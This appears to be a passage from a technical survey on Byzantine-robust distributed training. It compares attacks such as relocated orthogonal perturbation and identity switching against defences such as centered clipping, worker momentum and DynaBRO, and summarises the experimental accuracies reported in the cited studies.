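Worker momentum and centered clipping did well against ALIE and IPM, but both attacks date from 2019, when most servers used rules without memory. Attackers can exploit other weaknesses in the newer defences. A server that uses centered clipping measures every vector relative to the previous combined vector, which attackers can work out. Worker momentum is designed for runs in which the same workers stay Byzantine throughout.

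### Hiding next to the reference point

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), an attack designed to target centered clipping. The server clips around v, the previous combined vector. It doesn't publish v, but it broadcasts the model at every step, so attackers can recover v by subtracting the new model from the old one and dividing by the learning rate.

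Earlier attacks place the forged vector near the current honest mean. Its difference from v is then partly the attack and partly the honest workers' own movement since the last step. When the server shortens this difference, it shrinks the attack, and what remains includes something useful for training. Özfatura and colleagues argue that centered clipping owes part of its good record to this mismatch. In ROP, the attackers avoid it as follows:

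1. They choose a target w between v and the honest mean, by default 90% of the way towards v.
2. They take a vector of ones and subtract its projection onto w, which leaves a vector p at right angles to w.
3. They scale p to length z and add it to v. Every attacker sends the result.

In the earlier example with two parameters, v is (1.0, 2.0) and the clipping radius τ is 1. If w = v and z = 1, worker E sends (1.89, 1.55), which is exactly 1 away from v, so the server leaves it unchanged. The output is (1.18, 1.91), which is 0.2 from the honest mean, no further than when E sent (−49, 52). In both cases, each attacker can shift the output by at most τ/n per step, so ROP has to do its damage over many steps.

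The attack can still work against clipping because clipping shortens a worker's difference from the reference vector v without changing its direction. Suppose five of 25 workers are attackers, the clipping threshold τ is 1, and the honest vectors all lie about 10 from v in unrelated directions, as they would in a large model with noisy gradients. After clipping, the 20 honest differences mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about √20, or 4.5. The five forged differences point the same way, so their sum has a length of 5. At the next step the honest sum points in a different direction, but the forged sum keeps nearly the same one because the attackers start from the same vector of ones every time.

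As v drifts, the honest differences begin to point back slightly, and the drift stops when their pull balances the attack. In this example, v stops about 2.6 from the honest mean, a quarter of an honest vector's distance from that mean. The radius affects how fast v drifts but not where it stops, as long as the server is shortening the honest vectors. Spread over all parameters, the bias is about 0.26 standard deviations of the honest vectors, compared with 0.05 for ALIE against a plain average.

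Checking angles instead of lengths wouldn't help either. A forged vector is v plus a small addition, so it points in much the same direction as v. With β = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, Özfatura and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity to v (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle) of 0.75 for forged vectors and only 0.3 for honest ones, so the honest vectors looked more like outliers.

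### What the relocated attack did

Özfatura and colleagues largely copied the 2021 CIFAR-10 tests of worker momentum, including the five attackers among 25 workers, and set z to 1. The table gives average accuracy over five runs with β = 0.99 and the same kind of data on every worker.

| Aggregation rule | ALIE | IPM | ROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 80.1% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
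| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 84.6% | 85.8% | 48.9% |
| Geometric median | 72.3% | 67.9% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.9% | 83.9% | 65.9% |

Momentum still helped, since without it centered clipping with τ = 1 reached 22.8% accuracy under ROP and 36.9% under ALIE. But it removed only half the damage from ROP, compared with nearly all the damage from ALIE. On CIFAR-100, the same defence reached 59.0% under ALIE and 19.2% under ROP. The gap was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, an easy dataset of clothing pictures, with 90.7% under ALIE and 83.8% under ROP.

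When workers used no momentum, a single ROP attacker among 25 workers lowered accuracy to 60.4%, while a single ALIE attacker left it at 87.0%. Momentum of β = 0.9 almost removed the threat from ROP, raising accuracy to 85.4%. With three ROP attackers and β = 0.99, accuracy was 65.9% when workers had similar data but 37.0% when their data differed. Accuracy under ALIE stayed above 80% in both cases.

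ROP was the most damaging attack in 56 of 64 combinations of aggregation rule, group size and momentum. ALIE sometimes did slightly more harm to the trimmed mean in groups of 50 or 100 workers. It also benefits more than ROP when honest workers' updates vary, because it scales its shift to their spread.

In these tests the attackers could see the honest gradients, but setting w = v removes the honest mean from the attack's formula. Özfatura and colleagues found this version quite effective too. It requires only the last two models and the learning rate, so ROP is harder to dismiss as unrealistic than ALIE.

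These failures don't contradict the convergence theorems for worker momentum. The theorem by Ruan and colleagues covers ROP against the trimmed mean, but it makes β depend on the step size. At the learning rate of 0.1 used here, β = 0.99 would satisfy the theorem only if L, the limit on how fast the gradient changes, were about 0.003, which is far smoother than neural-network losses usually are. The tests also fell outside the guarantee for centered clipping, which requires a well-matched radius and half as many attackers. The radius matters even without attackers, since training then failed to converge with a radius of τ = 0.1, β = 0.99 and very different data on each worker.

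### Moving the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues proposed a defence called sequential centered clipping, which changes the reference point several times within one step. The server sorts the vectors by their cosine similarity to v and divides them into three clusters. It then forms groups of three by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. It averages the first group, clips the result against v, and uses the output as the reference for the next group, repeating this until it has processed all nine groups.

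The attackers can't predict the later reference points. The sorting also helps, because identical forged vectors have the same similarity to v and so tend to land in one cluster, which means each group contains at most one of them. With β = 0.9, the server's accuracy under every attack in the study was close to its accuracy without an attack.

Özfatura and colleagues tested their method against ROP in its original form, not a version redesigned for the new defence, so their claim of "complete robustness against ROP" is too strong. Attackers still know the first reference point, and they could spread themselves over several clusters by sending vectors with different similarities to v. Özfatura and colleagues identify this spreading as a weakness, most visible under ALIE.

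### Taking turns at being Byzantine

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* points out that the impossibility theorem also covers methods with memory if the attackers can change at every step. If a new random fifth of the workers is Byzantine at each step, every worker sends the proof's rare, extreme gradients equally often, just as in the all-honest case, so even perfect records would not help the server distinguish the two cases.

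Few attackers could take over new machines that fast. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studies what happens when the identities of the Byzantine workers change only occasionally. Such changes could plausibly occur without an elaborate plan, because workers join and leave, hardware fails intermittently, and software updates can open or close security holes.

Their attack on worker momentum needs three workers, A, B and C, of whom only one is Byzantine at any moment. At β = 0.99, a worker's running average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. The workers take turns of about 33 steps:

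1. At the start of its turn, the Byzantine worker puts one very large false gradient into its running average, just enough to bias the average by a chosen vector b.
2. For the rest of the turn it adds b to every gradient, which keeps the bias at b.
3. When the turn ends, the worker computes honest gradients again, but its average still contains the false ones. The bias shrinks by 1% per step and is still 0.51b when the worker's next turn begins, 67 steps later.

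At the end of C's turn, the biases are b for C, 0.72b for B and 0.51b for A. No unbiased average is left for the server to find, and a median would be off by about 0.72b. The attackers can make b as large as they like. (A worker could escape by restarting its running average after an attack, but it would have to know that it had been compromised.)

This takes three switches per 100 steps, or 300 in a run of 10,000. Under the theory, longer runs should use a larger β, which makes the attack easier because each worker stays biased for longer. Dorfman and colleagues tried the attack on a loss with two parameters over 3,000 steps. At β = 0.995 it needed only 45 switches. The error levelled off well above the optimum and was higher when b was larger. With one fixed attacker, a larger b did not clearly do more harm.

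### Averaging within a single step

Dorfman and colleagues' remedy, DynaBRO, moves the averaging inside each step, where identities have less time to change. At each step the server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Every worker computes $2^J$ gradients at the current model. The server applies its usual rule to the workers' first gradients, to their averages over half the gradients, and to their averages over all of them. With $F_0$, $F_{J-1}$ and $F_J$ for the three outputs, the server uses

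$$F_0 + 2^J\,(F_J - F_{J-1})$$

The factor $2^J$ exactly compensates for the rarity of large values of J. Averaging over J cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the rule's expected output for the largest batch allowed. In a run of 10,000 steps, that batch has 8,192 gradients per worker, so the noise that can hide an attack is about 90 times smaller than in one gradient. Each worker still computes only about 13 gradients per step on average, but individual steps are noisier.

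DynaBRO keeps no memory between steps. The impossibility theorem still doesn't apply to it, because it averages many gradients from each worker, which requires tracking who sent each gradient within a step. Attackers can therefore change identities between steps as often as they like.

A worker that turns Byzantine in the middle of a step is more dangerous, since the factor $2^J$ could magnify its false gradients. The server therefore checks whether $F_J$ and $F_{J-1}$ are further apart than the noise in honest gradients would explain, and if so uses $F_0$ alone. Dorfman and colleagues prove that DynaBRO tolerates mid-step changes in about √T of its T steps without converging more slowly, ignoring constants and logarithms. Beyond that, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of such steps. The proof assumes that all workers share the same data and that every honest gradient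 is within a fixed distance of the true one. The server must know that distance.

In a test on MNIST, eight of 17 workers reversed their gradients, and a new set of eight was drawn every K steps. The server used the trimmed mean. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100. Momentum with β = 0.9 still did well at K = 20 but got worse as the changes became more frequent, while DynaBRO was stable down to K = 5. Momentum broke down when K was roughly equal to its memory length, which is about 100 steps for β = 0.99 and 10 steps for β = 0.9.

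A second test used CIFAR-10, median aggregation and the IPM attack, with workers turning Byzantine at random for 10 or 50 steps. Momentum of 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when few workers were Byzantine at once, but DynaBRO did much better when more were, sometimes a majority. Every method computed the same total number of gradients, so DynaBRO got no advantage from its larger batches. But the experiments left out the mid-step check and drew attackers at random instead of using the three-worker schedule, so they support the full method less strongly than the theory does.

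### Fitting the forgery to the rule

Attackers can also adapt by finding the input that most distorts a particular rule's output. In *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023) use the sensitivity curve, a standard tool from robust statistics that shows how far a rule's output moves when someone adds a given value to the data. The attackers compute the curve for the server's rule and all send the smallest value at which it peaks.

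For a plain average, larger forged values always do more harm, so the curve has no peak. For the trimmed mean, the most harmful forged value is just inside the range that the server keeps. Schroth and colleagues also attacked two rules that judge each value by its distance from the median, in units of the data's spread. Talwar's rule drops anything more than 2.8 units away, so the attackers send a value right at the cut-off. Tukey's biweight gradually reduces a value's weight to zero at 4.7 units, and a forged value does the most harm at 2.1 units.

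They simulated 32 agents that exchanged models directly, without a server, to learn a linear regression with ten parameters. Each rule generally did worst under the attack designed for it, although the attack on Tukey's rule hurt Talwar's slightly more. Their conclusion that every rule diverges deserves some caution, because the trimmed mean in the simulation discarded only 7% of the values from each end, which gives little protection against a larger share of attackers, even when their attack is crude.

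None of these rules has memory, and the attack has no obvious way around worker momentum. Momentum brings the honest values closer together, so the most harmful forged value moves closer to the median. Schroth and colleagues suggest the defender could switch randomly between rules or settings, but didn't test this.

The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks choose the forged vector using distances between whole vectors. In Min-Max, the attackers push it as far as they can while keeping its distance from every honest vector within the largest distance between any two honest vectors. Min-Sum sets a similar limit on the total squared distance. In the idealised model used earlier for Krum, both attacks allow a z of about 1, whereas ALIE's own formula allows only 0.25 for five attackers among 25 workers. This is consistent with Özfatura and colleagues' description of these attacks as significantly more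 damaging than ALIE. But like ALIE, they depend on the spread of the honest vectors, so momentum weakens them in the same proportion. The same is true of the ByzFL versions of ALIE that search for the most damaging z at each step.

In their November 2026 study of Muon, Malinovsky and colleagues also let the attackers test forgeries on the server's rule, the geometric median of randomly paired vectors, before sending one. At each step, the attackers prepared four candidates. Three shifted the honest mean against its own direction by between 4 and 13 standard deviations, and the fourth was −5 times the honest mean. The attackers ran the rule on each candidate, with the same random pairing the server was about to use, and sent the one whose output agreed least with the honest mean.

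With the geometric median, accuracy fell from 88.1% to about 36%. With plain averaging it fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, so the geometric median protected the model somewhat, even though the attackers had chosen their forgeries against it. The attackers had the advantage of knowing the random pairing, but they could choose from only four forgeries. The attack also judges each forgery by a single step, so a push at right angles to the gradient, like ROP's, would score poorly however much harm it did over a whole run.

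### Keeping the same direction

Özfatura and colleagues tested how much attacks depend on repetition by reversing the sign of ALIE's shift at every other step. They kept the size of the shift the same, so each step was as biased as before. Ordinary ALIE defeats the trimmed mean without momentum, but training converged normally against the alternating version.

ALIE's direction is steady because it comes from the spread of the honest gradients, which changes slowly. Momentum makes the shift smaller but also more consistent. The average cosine similarity between the shifts at consecutive steps rose from 0.94 without momentum to 0.995 at β = 0.9 and 0.999 at β = 0.99.

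In IPM, the attackers always send a negative multiple of the current honest mean, so the attack changes direction whenever the honest gradient does. Against an average-like rule, this mostly slows training. With five attackers among 25 and ε = 0.2, the setting Özfatura and colleagues used, the average is 76% of the honest mean and still points the right way. This probably explains why centered clipping with τ = 1 held up so well against IPM. PoisonedFL, an attack on federated learning, starts from the similar premise that many attacks partly cancel themselves out because their direction changes between rounds, so it keeps its own direction consistent over many rounds.

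Momentum can also make a gradient-following attack more consistent. Malinovsky and colleagues tested an attack that shifts each parameter by about 0.45 standard deviations against the sign of the honest mean. They used the Muon optimizer and gave the workers very different data.

| β | No attack | Directional attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.5% | 73.4% | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 |
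| 0.9 | 88.0% | 74.0% | 14.0 |
| 0.97 | 78.3% | 51.0% | 27.3 |

The damage rises steadily with β, whereas ALIE's damage fell with β when workers had similar data. A likely reason for the rise is that a long memory makes the honest mean change direction slowly, so the attack does too. Meanwhile, most of the spread among honest workers comes from differences in their data, which momentum can't remove, so the permitted shift hardly shrinks. The experiment doesn't separate this from other effects of heavy momentum in a run of only 500 steps.

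Of the attacks described here, the three-worker attack on momentum involves the most planning ahead, because its schedule depends on how long each worker's average stays biased. ROP and ALIE use the same method at every step, and the query attack takes only the next update into account.

### Requirements and tests

| Attack | What the attackers need | Result against defences with memory |
|---|---|---|
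| ROP | The last two models and the learning rate; the default version also uses the honest mean | Beat momentum with centered clipping, the trimmed mean and the geometric median; sequential clipping largely stopped it |
| Switching identities | The value of β and access to each worker in turn | Beat worker momentum; DynaBRO withstood random switching |
| Sensitivity-curve attack | The rule and the honest values, or estimates of them | Tested only on rules without memory |
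| Query attack | The rule, the honest vectors and the random pairing | Lowered accuracy by 52 points against momentum with the geometric median |

Access is the hardest requirement for the switching attack, because an outsider would have to compromise every machine at some point, although never many at once. Registering participants in advance stops an attacker from posing as a different worker, but the attacker could still break into a registered worker's machine.

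Researchers have tested newer defences against only some of these attacks. Malinovsky and colleagues' tests in November 2026 covered ALIE, IPM, reversed gradients, copies of an honest worker's vector, the directional attack and the query attack, but not ROP or switching identities. In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues proved a theorem that covers every attack by a fixed set of workers, but not attacks by a set that changes.
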